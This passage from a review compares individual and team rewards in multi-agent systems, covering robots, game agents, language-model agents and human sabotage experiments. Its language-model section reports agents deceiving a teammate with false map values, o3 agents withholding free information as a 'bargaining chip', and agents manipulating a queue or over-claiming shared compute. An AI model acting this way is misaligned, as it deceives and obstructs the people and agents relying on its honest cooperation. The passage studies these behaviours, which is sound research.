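| Individual, with a penalty when the teammate loses the ball | 20% | 46% | 34% | 36% | 22% | 42% |

With the purely individual reward, the teammate had the ball less than either opponent did, yet the pair scored 74% of all goals, more than the 66% they scored when the learner had a reason to look after its teammate. The learner seems to have kept the ball for itself, but if it did, the pair's share of the goals did not fall. The learner may have been the better scorer, like the fast robot that increases the total by pushing a slow one aside. Zhao and colleagues report shares of goals and possession, but not how often the learner took the ball from its teammate,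 so obstruction can only be inferred.

The next experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives even less support to the idea that individual rewards make teammates fight over the ball. They froze the attacking agent and trained a new one beside it with the same individual reward. The new agent became a defender that protected the goal, won the ball back and passed it to the attacker, and the pair scored 76% of the goals. With the attacker's behaviour fixed, the new agent earned its rewards by doing work that the attacker neglected. Two agents that learn at the same time might not divide the work so neatly. When Zhao and colleagues trained both at once, using a single policy and various rewards that included a team reward for goals and possession, the agents learned nothing useful. These experiments were preliminary, and the published figures do not show how much results varied between training runs.

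### Tasks in which individual rewards work as well or better

The largest advantage for individual rewards comes from a simulation of drones. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) simulates drones that set out from a base to carry out tasks scattered over a grid, such as inspecting wind turbines. Each task takes one to five time steps of work, and several drones can work on it together. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every task and all have enough battery left to return.

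On the smallest grid, five by five points, the two reward rules gave similar success rates, although drones with individual rewards usually needed fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid in stages to eight by eight and raised the number of drones from 10 to 26 to keep the density of tasks at about 40%. The success rate stayed close to 100% with individual rewards, but with the team reward it fell drastically and missions ran close to the 600-step limit. Li and Li attribute the drop to credit assignment. But the grid and the team grew together, so the experiment does not separate the effect of distance from that of team size. They also tuned the training settings on the individual-reward version, which may have put the team reward at a disadvantage.

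In each time step the drones act one after another, and each receives an individual reward equal to the amount of remaining work that its own action removed. Once all the work is finished, a drone also receives a bonus for its remaining battery. The reward for removing work is close to a marginal contribution, so a drone's reward rises when the team's result improves.

Drones can still compete for credit, because work that one drone completes is no longer available to another. But a drone can win that credit only by doing the work first, which is what the designer wants. Li and Li did not measure obstruction, and drones in their simulation cannot physically obstruct one another, because Li and Li assume that drones avoid collisions automatically and do not get in each other's way when working on the same task.

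Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found a similar advantage for individual rewards with only four agents. Their agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft. An agent earns a point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, plus small rewards for staying healthy. When each agent instead received the sum of all four agents' rewards, the agents reached fewer achievements. Ye and colleagues think the shared signal was noisier and so harder to optimise.

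In this world, one agent earning credit usually doesn't stop the others from earning it too. If one agent builds a furnace, the others can still earn the point for building their own. Agents also benefit from each other's work, because they can use crafting tables that others have left behind. More than 90% of the time, agents used another agent's table rather than their own, whereas picking among four agents' tables at random would give 75%. These self-interested agents helped one another without being rewarded for it. Raw materials are a partial exception, because when two agents try to mine the same block in the same step, only one of them gets it.

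Ye and colleagues also tried to make the agents compete by letting them attack one another. Each attack gave the attacker 1 point and took 0.5 points from the victim. Agents then kept further apart and reached fewer achievements than with ordinary individual rewards. This is evidence that rewarding agents for harming each other lowers their output, but not evidence about individual rewards in general, since the ordinary version of the game has no attack action. The scoring also shows why social welfare has to leave out such bonuses. When the rewards for changes in health are included, a typical attack adds 1.05 points to the attacker's reward and takes 0.6 from the victim's, so the group's total reward rises by 0.45 points although nobody has achieved anything. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by counting achievements.

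In a third task, the game Space Invaders, players move along the bottom of the screen and shoot at rows of aliens. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained two agents to play it, rewarding each agent either for its own score or for the sum of both scores. They ran every algorithm five times. The choice of reward had little effect, whether the agents learned independently or with an algorithm that used both agents' actions during training.

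Lee and colleagues explain that the agents can move past each other, so each can do well without coordinating with its partner. That also rules out physical blocking. Both agents also learned with one shared network, so anything that worked for one was immediately available to the other.

The unmodified version of Space Invaders would have been more revealing, because it rewards a player whenever the other player is hit. Lee and colleagues removed this reward to make the task cooperative, which also removed an agent's clearest incentive to let its partner be hit.

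### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the experiments rewarded individual agents for different things. The drone simulation rewarded work that advanced the whole mission, and Balch's foraging task rewarded a delivery that added one to the team's total. His soccer experiment rewarded a robot for being nearest the ball. A robot that prevented a goal earned nothing, and one that tried to and failed lost a point. An individual reward can therefore produce a poor team because it rewards the wrong behavior, even if no agent obstructs another.

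The tasks also differed in whether agents could block one another for credit, since several had either no credit to compete for or no way for one agent to obstruct another. The tunnel-digging task in the table, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025), was much more crowded than the others.

| Experiment | Agents on the team | Better reward | Is credit contestable? | Can agents obstruct one another? |
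|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balch, soccer | 4 | Team | Yes, only the nearest robot earns it | Only by crowding round the ball |
| Balch, foraging | 1–8 | Individual | Yes, each object counts once | Hardly, because of built-in avoidance |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | Individual | Yes, there is one ball | Yes, by keeping the ball |
| Li and Li | 10–26 in the grid comparison | Individual | Yes, each piece of work counts once | No |
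| Ye and colleagues | 4 | Individual | Mostly not | To a limited extent |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | Little difference | Yes, each alien counts once | Not physically |
| Aina and Ha | 1–5 | Little difference | Mainly through access to the tunnel | Yes, in a narrow tunnel |

The successes of individual rewards are weak evidence that blocking isn't a problem, because in most of them an agent with a motive to hold up a teammate had no good way to do it. The main exception is the matches in the team-sports simulator, where the only teammate that may have lost out was a scripted player. But the experiments don't show that individual rewards lead to blocking either. The only clear win for a team reward is in Balch's soccer experiment, where the lack of a defender is a simpler explanation than blocking.

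Crowding can ruin a team's output whether robots are rewarded individually or as a team. In the simulation by Aina and Ha, robots travel down a narrow tunnel, pick up a pellet and carry it home, so robots going in meet robots coming out. Every robot receives small rewards for moving towards its goal and, when it isn't carrying anything, a penalty for colliding with another robot. The larger rewards, for picking up and delivering pellets, go either to the robot that did it or to all robots equally. Both rules worked with one or two robots, but learning became unreliable under both with about three or more. Aina and Ha show a typical jam in which four robots trained with the team reward are stuck in the tunnel. No robot gained from the jam at another's expense, so this was interference rather than blocking.

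Aina and Ha cleared the tunnel by giving the robots "virtual pheromones", a map of recent activity that each robot could read in the cells around it, and by adding robots to the team one at a time during training. With five robots, some learned to rest outside while the others worked. In a separate comparison of algorithms, teams of eight using the full method made 110 deliveries per episode. Ordinary independent learners peaked at 99 deliveries with three robots and fell to 35 with eight. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training teams, made only 2 deliveries with eight robots.

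The resting robots resemble the "lazy agents" of the earlier football example, but here idleness helps the team. A team reward rewards a robot for staying out of the way, while an individual reward would give it almost nothing unless it joined the queue. Individual rewards might therefore cause more jams once robots are skilled enough to use the tunnel. Aina and Ha's comparison cannot show whether this happens, because they combined the pheromones only with the team reward.

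Team size matters because each teammate adds noise to a shared reward. In the earlier calculation, an agent needed about 72 runs of each kind to detect a gain of one item in its own return. If the agent receives a team reward instead, and every teammate's return varies independently and by the same amount, the variance of the team's total grows in proportion to the number of agents. The number of runs needed to detect the same gain grows in the same proportion.

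| Agents sharing the reward | Runs of each kind needed to detect a gain of one item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 |
| 2 | 144 |
| 4 | 288 |
| 10 | 720 |
| 26 | 1,872 |

This simple model fits the small difference between rewards in two-player Space Invaders and the team reward's collapse in the largest drone team, but it doesn't fit two other results. The team reward failed in the two-on-two matches even though there was only one learner, although the scripted players' gains and losses of the ball also added noise to the learner's reward. It succeeded with four soccer robots, which had little to learn because each had only nine possible policies. Whether a team reward works can therefore depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the size of the team.

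The noise also affects whether agents learn not to block. In the delivery example, blocking lowers the team's total by three items, so under a team reward the loss is three times as large as the gain in the table. Because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect, a team of ten would need about 80 runs of each kind to detect this loss, instead of 720. A team reward may therefore discourage blocking that causes large losses before it teaches agents much about smaller contributions. In a team of 26, however, detecting even this loss would take about 208 runs of each kind.

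### Measuring blocking directly

None of these team experiments counted how often one agent obstructed another for credit, although some of the simulators already tracked information that could help. Each of Aina and Ha's robots received its own collision count as an input, so researchers could use the same simulation to compare collisions under the two reward rules. Ye and colleagues modified their environment to track which agent had placed each block, which would help identify an agent that walled off a teammate. In the team-sports simulator, the state shows who has the ball, but a change of possession between teammates could be a pass or a theft.

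Kaminka (2025) describes foraging swarms in which each robot monitors its own collisions and adapts how it avoids them, using a reward based on the time between collisions. That reward helps a robot lose less time, but a collision count alone cannot establish blocking because it doesn't show who gained. An agent can also block a teammate without a collision, such as by parking in a doorway that the teammate then avoids.

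A better way to measure blocking is to identify events that could be blocking and then check who benefited. Which events to look for depends on the environment. In Overcooked, a cooking game often used to study teamwork, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and need the same pots and passages.

| Environment | Event to count | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | A cook stands in front of a pot while its partner waits with an ingredient | The cook is about to serve the finished soup |
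| Warehouse | A robot stays in a doorway or aisle while a loaded teammate waits | A queue further ahead is holding up both robots |
| Foraging | An agent takes the item a teammate was about to reach, although another was closer | The teammate was heading for something else |
| Football | A player takes the ball from a teammate, or shoots when a teammate has a much better chance | The player could not see the teammate |

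The experimenter should divide the number of events by the number of opportunities. Otherwise a robot that rarely meets its teammate would appear more cooperative than one that meets its teammate constantly. The experimenter can then apply the rerun test from the doorway example to a sample of each type of event.

An experimenter could measure how much of the obstruction comes from competition for credit by combining the two earlier checks. Suppose pairs of warehouse robots train under each of four conditions, with either individual or team rewards and either shared or separate shelves. The experimenter counts obstructions per 100 times a loaded teammate approaches the doorway. This example is invented.

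| | One shared shelf | Separate shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 18 | 8 |
| Team reward | 9 | 7 |

With a shared shelf, switching to a team reward removes 9 obstructions. With separate shelves, the same switch removes 1, perhaps because robots with a team reward drive less. The remaining 8 occur only when credit is both individual and contestable, so they are the best estimate of blocking for credit. About 7 other obstructions would remain even with a team reward and separate shelves, so they are due to traffic. Each condition needs several independently trained pairs, because one pair may learn a bad habit that others do not.

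Researchers could run a further test in Space Invaders by restoring the reward a player receives when its partner is hit. An agent might then earn points by not shooting the aliens that are firing at its partner. Because agents in this game can pass through each other, researchers could not mistake this withholding of help for congestion.

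## Experiments with language-model agents

The robots and game players in the earlier experiments started with random actions and learned from their scores. A language model has already learned to write text, and a program turns it into an agent by describing a situation in words, asking it for an action, carrying out that action and describing the result. In the experiments below, researchers did not train the models on their scores, unlike in Shapley-based training, where a model's reward reflects its average marginal contribution. An individual reward was a goal written into the prompt, the text the model receives, usually with a running score beside it. An agent can therefore obstruct a teammate on its first attempt, without having discovered the tactic by chance, but it can also ignore the score.

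### A packer that takes the picker's work

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated fifteen ways groups of language-model agents can go wrong. One resembles the doorway example. A picker carries items from shelves to a transfer zone, and a packer ships them from there. The packer works faster, so it is often idle, and an idle agent loses 0.1 points per second. The agents cannot talk to each other, but both see the number of items in the transfer zone and each agent's last action and score. Their names suggest their jobs, but no rule stops either agent from doing the other's.

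The paper's introduction mentions "shared rewards", but the simulation's rules reward agents individually. Whichever agent completes an operation gets 10 points, and each agent tries to maximise its own score. The packers may not all have understood these rules. One wrote that it could earn points only by packing, although the rules also award points for picking.

Huang and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with each of two models. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer did some of the picker's work in nine runs, starting with the first item in four and the second item in five. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the packer kept to its own job in all ten runs, however low its score fell. In one log, a packer set out to intercept the picker and take a keyboard from it. In another, the packer fetched the item itself because the picker had a long way to go. The nine runs include both kinds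 of behaviour, and Huang and colleagues did not count interceptions separately.

These role changes may have been good for the group. Suppose the picker needs 100 seconds to fetch an item and the packer would need 60. If the packer waits, it loses 10 points for idling and earns 10 for packing, while the picker earns 10, so the pair earns 10 in total. If the packer fetches the item itself, it earns 10 points for picking and 10 for packing. Even if the picker idles for those 60 seconds and loses 6 points, the pair earns 14, and the item is ready 40 seconds sooner. The group gains much less if the packer takes an item from a picker that is already on its way back, because the picker has done most of the work and the points for picking simply go to the packer instead.

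Huang and colleagues define a harmful role change as one that lowers the group's performance, but they recorded only whether agents changed roles, not how many items the pair shipped. They also attribute the changes to the idling penalty but report no runs without it. Repeating the simulation with a team reward would help test this explanation, but the experimenter would have to count interceptions rather than role changes. A packer with a team reward would still change roles to help with slow picking, but it would have little reason to intercept an item the picker was already carrying.

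### Competing for the best part of a job

Another of their simulations tested whether agents would leave unattractive work to each other. Three agents had five rounds to divide a project into three steps, each with its own reward and required time. The agents spoke in turn, and each could claim one step. The project succeeded only if every step had exactly one agent at the end. The prompt described the agents as self-confident and reward-seeking, but also included an instruction to consider the interest of the system. In some conditions it included a warning that the system would fail if any step remained unassigned.

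| Reward per unit of time for the three steps | Warning about failure | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 1.25, 1.00 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 1.50, 1.00, 0.67 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2.00, 1.25, 1.00 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 1.50, 1.00, 0.67 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 2.00, 1.25, 0.25 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

Half of the 18 runs failed. Huang and colleagues measure the inequality between steps as the gap between the best and the worst, but this gap does not explain the failures well. It is 1.00 in both the third row, where only one run failed, and the last row, where every run did. The number of very unattractive steps may matter more. Among the runs with a warning, one in six failed when there were no such steps, and five in six failed when there was at least one. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

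This behaviour is closer to free-riding than to blocking, because an agent that holds out for a better step gains nothing when a teammate produces less.

A simulation with two drones fits the definition of blocking better. In each round, a coordinator chose several map cells for the drones to explore, each with a value from −1 to 2. Only the first drone could see the true values. It reported them to the second drone, which chose a cell. The first drone then took one of the remaining cells. Each drone was supposed to put the team's score first and its own score second.

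The first drone gave false values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In the run that Huang and colleagues describe round by round, it made the best cell look worse than the second-best in all four rounds. The second drone chose the second-best cell each time, so the first drone collected 8 points and the second 4. With honest reports, the second drone could have taken the best cells, which would have reversed the scores.

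The team scored 12 points in that run, the highest possible total. The first drone gained as many points as the second lost, so the lies didn't lower the team's score and were compatible with putting the team first. A drone with these priorities has no reason to tell the truth when a lie only changes who gets the points. However, Huang and colleagues report no runs in which the drones had only the team goal, so some of the false reports may have been mistakes.

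In the simulation that came closest to comparing individual and team goals, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each asked for between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/total)². When all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one of them asks for 5 instead, it gets 4.54 and the others get 3.63 each. That agent gains about half a unit while the other four lose about one and a half between them, just as an agent blocking a shared doorway gains at the others' expense.

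Huang and colleagues tested three prompts and repeated each condition three times. The first prompt told the agents to put the quality of their own work first, the second to put the team goal of staying within the server's capacity first, and the third to pursue both without a stated priority. The server worked more efficiently under the second and third prompts, but the agents still asked for too much under all three.

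Raising the price of obstruction also changed the outcome when three agents competed for a single processor. Each had a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage to run, and there were only 20 cheap hours. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the agent that went first moved the third agent ahead of the second. The reason recorded in one log was that the move would destabilise competitors at no cost. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to finish both stages and the second did not finish its job. This outcome was less common when the move cost $80, and the alliance between the first and third agents was short-lived.

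These agents were rivals without a shared task, and the manoeuvre may not have harmed the group. If they had taken turns, all three would have finished the first stage in 18 hours, but none would have had enough left for the second. Whether the group was worse off depends on how much a finished job is worth.

### Withholding information that is free to share

In all of these simulations, agents could gain something from one another's loss. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this motive as far as the rules allowed. Ten agents, all running on the same model, play employees of a company for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures, are divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. In its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it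 likes. A public directory shows who holds what.

Sending information costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. Each finished task earns $10,000, listed beside the name of the agent that submitted the task, but all agents are instructed in the prompt to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. An agent that withholds information therefore earns no more under the rules and acts against its instructions.

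The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, because an agent asks in one round and submits in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can do this ten times in 20 rounds, which gives 200 tasks. A scripted version of the policy completed 204 on average, because as pieces spread, agents more often already had what they needed.

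Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight language models five times, and none reached this ceiling. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 16.9% of the ceiling, while the smaller o3-mini completed 103, or 50.4%.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unwilling to help or unable to do the work. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, and the agents decided whether to send what others asked for. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the ceiling.

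| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When the system answered requests automatically, o3 came within about 5% of the ceiling, so it could ask for information and submit tasks well. When the system made the requests instead, o3 did no better than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. It answered requests readily but seldom made enough of its own, so its output almost tripled when the system made them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini failed mainly because they withheld information.

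### Why automating requests made two models worse

The results for o3-mini and GPT-5 mini don't fit this explanation neatly. When requests were automated, o3-mini's output fell from 103 tasks to 35 and GPT-5 mini's from 79 to 38. Automation means agents no longer have to make requests themselves, but it leaves them as free to withhold information as before. If withholding were the whole problem, their output should have stayed low or improved a little.

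Part of the drop came from tasks that agents could have submitted but did not. o3-mini submitted 95% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces in the ordinary version, but only 61% when requests were automated. If it had submitted the rest, it would have completed about 58 tasks instead of 35, and probably more, since each unsubmitted task also took up one of an agent's two places. That still leaves most of the drop unexplained.

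The number of messages may explain some of the remainder. The automatic system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round. With o3-mini, the number of messages per run rose from roughly 450 to about 800, judging by the number per task, while the agents completed a third as many tasks. An agent reading a long list of requests may miss some of them or fail to notice that its own task is ready. The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell from 95% to 77%, which could reflect either overload or a decision to withhold.

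GPT-5 mini's figures are harder to attribute to withholding. It answered 65% of requests when the system made them, up from 45%, yet its output halved. The share of requests answered is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because an agent may not answer a request if another holder has already sent the piece. In a version with 20 agents, the scripted policy reached the ceiling while answering only 85% of requests.

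Overload may have affected o3 too. In the ordinary version, it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had everything it needed. Selfishness cannot explain this, because leaving a finished task unsubmitted helps nobody, including the agent itself. When the system answered requests, o3 submitted every such task, but it also had only about 4 messages to deal with per completed task instead of 29. A cleaner test would automate both requests and submissions, leaving agents to decide only whether to send what others had asked for.

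### Bonuses, instructions and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues then tried three small changes to the ordinary version, each on its own. The first added instructions to the prompt telling agents to ask for everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of the value of a task, for each piece it truthfully shared. The third hid how much revenue the other agents had earned. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

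| Model | Ordinary version | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Revenues hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

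The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. This is the best evidence that o3 had been unwilling to share, since a payment doesn't make a model more capable. The bonus is larger than 10% suggests, because teammates who supply all four pieces of a task earn $4,000 between them. Although the bonus paid only for sharing, the share of ready tasks that o3 submitted rose from 45% to 77%, while the share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%. Mentioning the bonus may have partly reminded o3 how the job was supposed to go. A version of the prompt that praised sharing without paying for it would show how much the money itself mattered.

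For the other seven models, explicit instructions raised output more than the bonus did. The instructions doubled the output of GPT-5 mini, which Yadav and colleagues had classed as unwilling rather than unable based on the automated conditions. But a model that shares more when told that sharing is part of the procedure may never have been unwilling to share.

Instructions worked better here than in the shared-server simulation, where telling agents to put the system's interest first did not stop them from asking for too much. The incentives may explain the difference. An agent loses nothing by sharing information, so an instruction only has to settle a choice between equally good options. Asking for less computing power makes an agent's work worse, and the instruction has to outweigh that loss.

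One condition hid revenues to test whether agents were competing to rank higher in the list of earnings. Three models with middling results, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini, improved by between a quarter and a half. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the changes were within the variation between runs. However, this condition also hid the public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, so reduced rivalry may explain little of the improvement. Agents may instead have stopped pursuing old plans for trades because they no longer reread them.

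### Can individual reward explain the withholding?

Under the rules of this experiment, withholding a piece never raised an agent's own revenue, and the prompt did not ask agents to maximise that revenue. An individual reward therefore cannot be the only cause of the withholding. The experiment had a team goal and a public record of what each agent had earned, but strictly speaking it had no individual reward.

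Withholding information might still have seemed useful to an agent for two reasons. First, it protects the agent's rank on the list of earnings. Nobody rewarded rank, but a model trained on many accounts of sales competitions might treat it as important. Second, the agent might also keep a piece of information to trade for one it needs. If its teammates send information only in exchange, giving a piece away weakens its bargaining position, and any teammate with a copy can then supply it to others.

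Trading was a poor strategy for every agent. The ten o3 agents each completed between three and four tasks in 20 rounds, whereas each could complete about 20 tasks under the scripted policy. Because the sender loses nothing by sharing, every agent does better when the whole group shares everything, even an agent that cares only about its own revenue. However, no single agent could bring this about by being the only one to share.

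The agents' reply format included a field for private thoughts, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting oneself first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5 mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The bargaining language, the good results when answers were automated and the response to the bonus suggest that o3 often withheld information on purpose.

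By contrast, only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries contained such phrases, although its output collapsed when the system made the requests. Overload or confusion is therefore a more likely explanation for the collapse than deliberate withholding.

The agents' recorded thoughts are weaker evidence of their motives than they appear. The sample reply in the prompt lists an agent's actions before its thoughts, so a model that follows the sample writes its explanation after choosing what to do. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that models may rationalise their choices in this way. The prompt in each round also included the agent's earlier thoughts, so a chance remark about leverage could become a lasting strategy. Some of the recorded thoughts also seem to come from runs outside the main comparison, since o3-mini averaged 27 tasks per run in the analysis of thoughts but 103 in the main comparison.

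Sharing information automatically is a practical remedy that does not depend on the agents' motives. When the system passed on the information, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini all reached more than 90% of the ceiling without any change in reward. A designer who wants agents to share documents can give them all access. This works only when the help is something a program can pass on, which excludes physical help such as a robot moving out of a doorway.

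### When sabotage costs a turn

Agents behaved differently when obstruction used a lot of energy. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) simulated five agents that spend energy whenever they generate text and shut down when their energy runs out. Each day, the agents recommend actions to one another and then choose their own. They can earn 200, 500 or 800 units of energy by answering an easy, medium or hard exam question. If several agents solve the same question, they split the reward. Agents can also give energy away, which is the only way to revive one that has shut down.

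Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of the group. In one version, an agent could also spend 10 units to sabotage a question, so that nobody earned anything from it that day. They ran this version five times with each goal, for up to 30 days per run. Only one of the five agents used sabotage, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. It did so four times, which was 8% of its actions.

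A purely selfish agent that understood the rules would hardly ever choose sabotage, so this restraint doesn't show that the agents were unwilling to harm one another. Sabotage used up the agent's action for the day. An agent with an even chance of solving a medium question would give up 250 units on average, before subtracting the cost of the text it would have written. The saboteur did not receive its teammate's reward, and the agents were not competing for rank. To test for restraint, the experimenters would have to let an agent take a question from a teammate and answer it itself.

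Recommendations were an easier way to interfere, since every agent had to make them anyway. Agents maximising their own energy more often recommended the same question to several others while choosing a different one themselves. If the others followed this advice, they would have to share a reward and the adviser would not. Some also asked the others for donations. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of self-serving behaviour, but they did not test whether the advisers earned more as a result.

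Agents picked the same question 12.8 times per run when they pursued their own energy and 8.6 times when they pursued the group's. This is probably because agents with the group goal spent more of their turns on donations, which left fewer of them competing for questions, and not because the others were selfish. In a version where text used less energy, no agent shut down or made donations, and the figures were 19.2 and 20.0. Removing the discussion before each decision raised them to about 21 under both goals. The collisions therefore look like failures of coordination, which were less common when the agents could talk first.

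The group goal did not clearly make the group better off. The three smaller models often gave energy to the two larger ones, which used it up quickly. Each of the smaller models earned more energy than it spent with individual goals, but none did with the group goal. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because it counts a donation as spending by the giver but not as income for the receiver. The five agents were active for almost the same time under both goals, with 109 agent-days per run for individual goals and 112 for the group goal.

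The experiments fit the theoretical condition that an agent must lose less by blocking than it gains. Agents often misreported or withheld information when they lost nothing by it, and they rarely sabotaged others at a loss to themselves when they gained nothing from it. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments differed in their models as well as in what agents lost by blocking. Hansen and colleagues used small models that can run on a local computer, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while o3 is a much larger commercial model.

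### Newer models and working teams

It is hard to predict from these results how newer models would behave. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more likely to leave their assigned roles in pursuit of reward, but they compared only two models in the warehouse. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its group's output, with a correlation of 0.16. But they tested only eight models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be reliably distinguished from chance, and their result doesn't rule out a fairly strong relation, positive or negative. Those eight models date from 2025, and the two in the warehouse simulation from 2024 and 2025.

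The ranking of models was fairly stable when Yadav and colleagues changed the length of the task. With 30 rounds instead of 20, o3 rose from 17% to about 25% of the ceiling, while Gemini 2.5 Pro remained near 80%. Doubling the number of agents to 20 left o3 at 18%, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 40% of the ceiling to 20% because its total output hardly changed. A team that works well in a small trial may therefore fail when its owner adds more agents, even if none of the agents has a reason to obstruct another.

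All three studies used simulations, so they cannot show how often agents block one another in commercial use. Yadav and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem, because real teams also face communication overhead and competing incentives. But the problem may be smaller in real teams if a company routes information automatically, uses one agent to direct the others, or keeps no individual scores.

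An operator looking for blocking in a working team would need records of what each agent knew, what others asked it for and when it replied, as well as the team's final output. Suppose several agents write parts of one program and the operator ranks them by their number of accepted changes. An agent that reviews a colleague's change could then gain by rejecting it. A high rejection rate alone would be weak evidence of blocking, since the rejected changes may have been faulty. The operator could have an independent reviewer judge a sample of them, then stop ranking the agents and check whether unjustified rejections became less common.

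## Evidence from people paid individually or by rank

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) cites a 1999 estimate that a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, based part of employees' pay on how they compared with one another. Some evidence from real workplaces separates individual rewards from relative rewards, which experiments with artificial agents often mix. A piece rate is an individual reward because it pays workers for each item they produce. A tournament is a relative reward because it pays a prize to whoever does best.

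Sabotage at work is hard to study because people hide it. Chowdhury and Gürtler found hardly any field studies outside sport, and much of what they report about companies is anecdotal. One anecdote is about Microsoft, which used to grade employees against one another, so those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. An engineer there said people openly sabotaged each other's work, and employees reportedly withheld information to keep colleagues from moving up the ranking.

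### Effort and sabotage in the laboratory

In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, students in Bonn and Erfurt could pay to sabotage one another. In each group of four, one student played an employer and three played workers for 30 rounds. The employer chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 and a gap of 0 to 192 between the winner's pay and the losers' pay. Each worker then chose an amount of effort, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, which lowered the output of each of the other two by that amount. Both cost the worker money. Luck also raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output received the winner's pay.

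Effort and sabotage both rose with the pay gap, as the tournament models predict, but by less than half the predicted amount. Compared with equal pay, the widest gap raised effort by 20.9 units per worker and sabotage by 8.2. Because each worker had two potential saboteurs, sabotage cancelled about 16 of the 21 extra units. Output rose by only 4.7 units, which could be due to chance.

Raising the total wage bill, by contrast, led workers to put in about 9 more units of effort but did not significantly change their sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that workers returned the employer's generosity by working harder rather than by sabotaging less, because extra effort also improved their own chances of winning, while less sabotage would have reduced them.

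Workers also sabotaged one another under equal pay, where sabotage only cost them money. They chose 5.7 units on average, compared with 11.0 in tournaments, so the prize may explain only about half of the sabotage in tournaments. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which people commit for material gain, from nastiness and punishment, which often bring no such gain. Some workers may have been punishing the employer, whose earnings depended on the group's output.

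These instructions called effort and sabotage "A" and "B". In a second version, Harbring and Irlenbusch described an employer and employees who chose how much to "work" and how much to "sabotage". In a third, the employer and employees could send text messages to the whole group.

| | Neutral wording | Employment wording | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, all rounds | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Sabotage under equal pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
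| Sabotage in tournaments | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Output per worker | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Rounds in which the employer chose equal pay | 29% | 29% | 60% |

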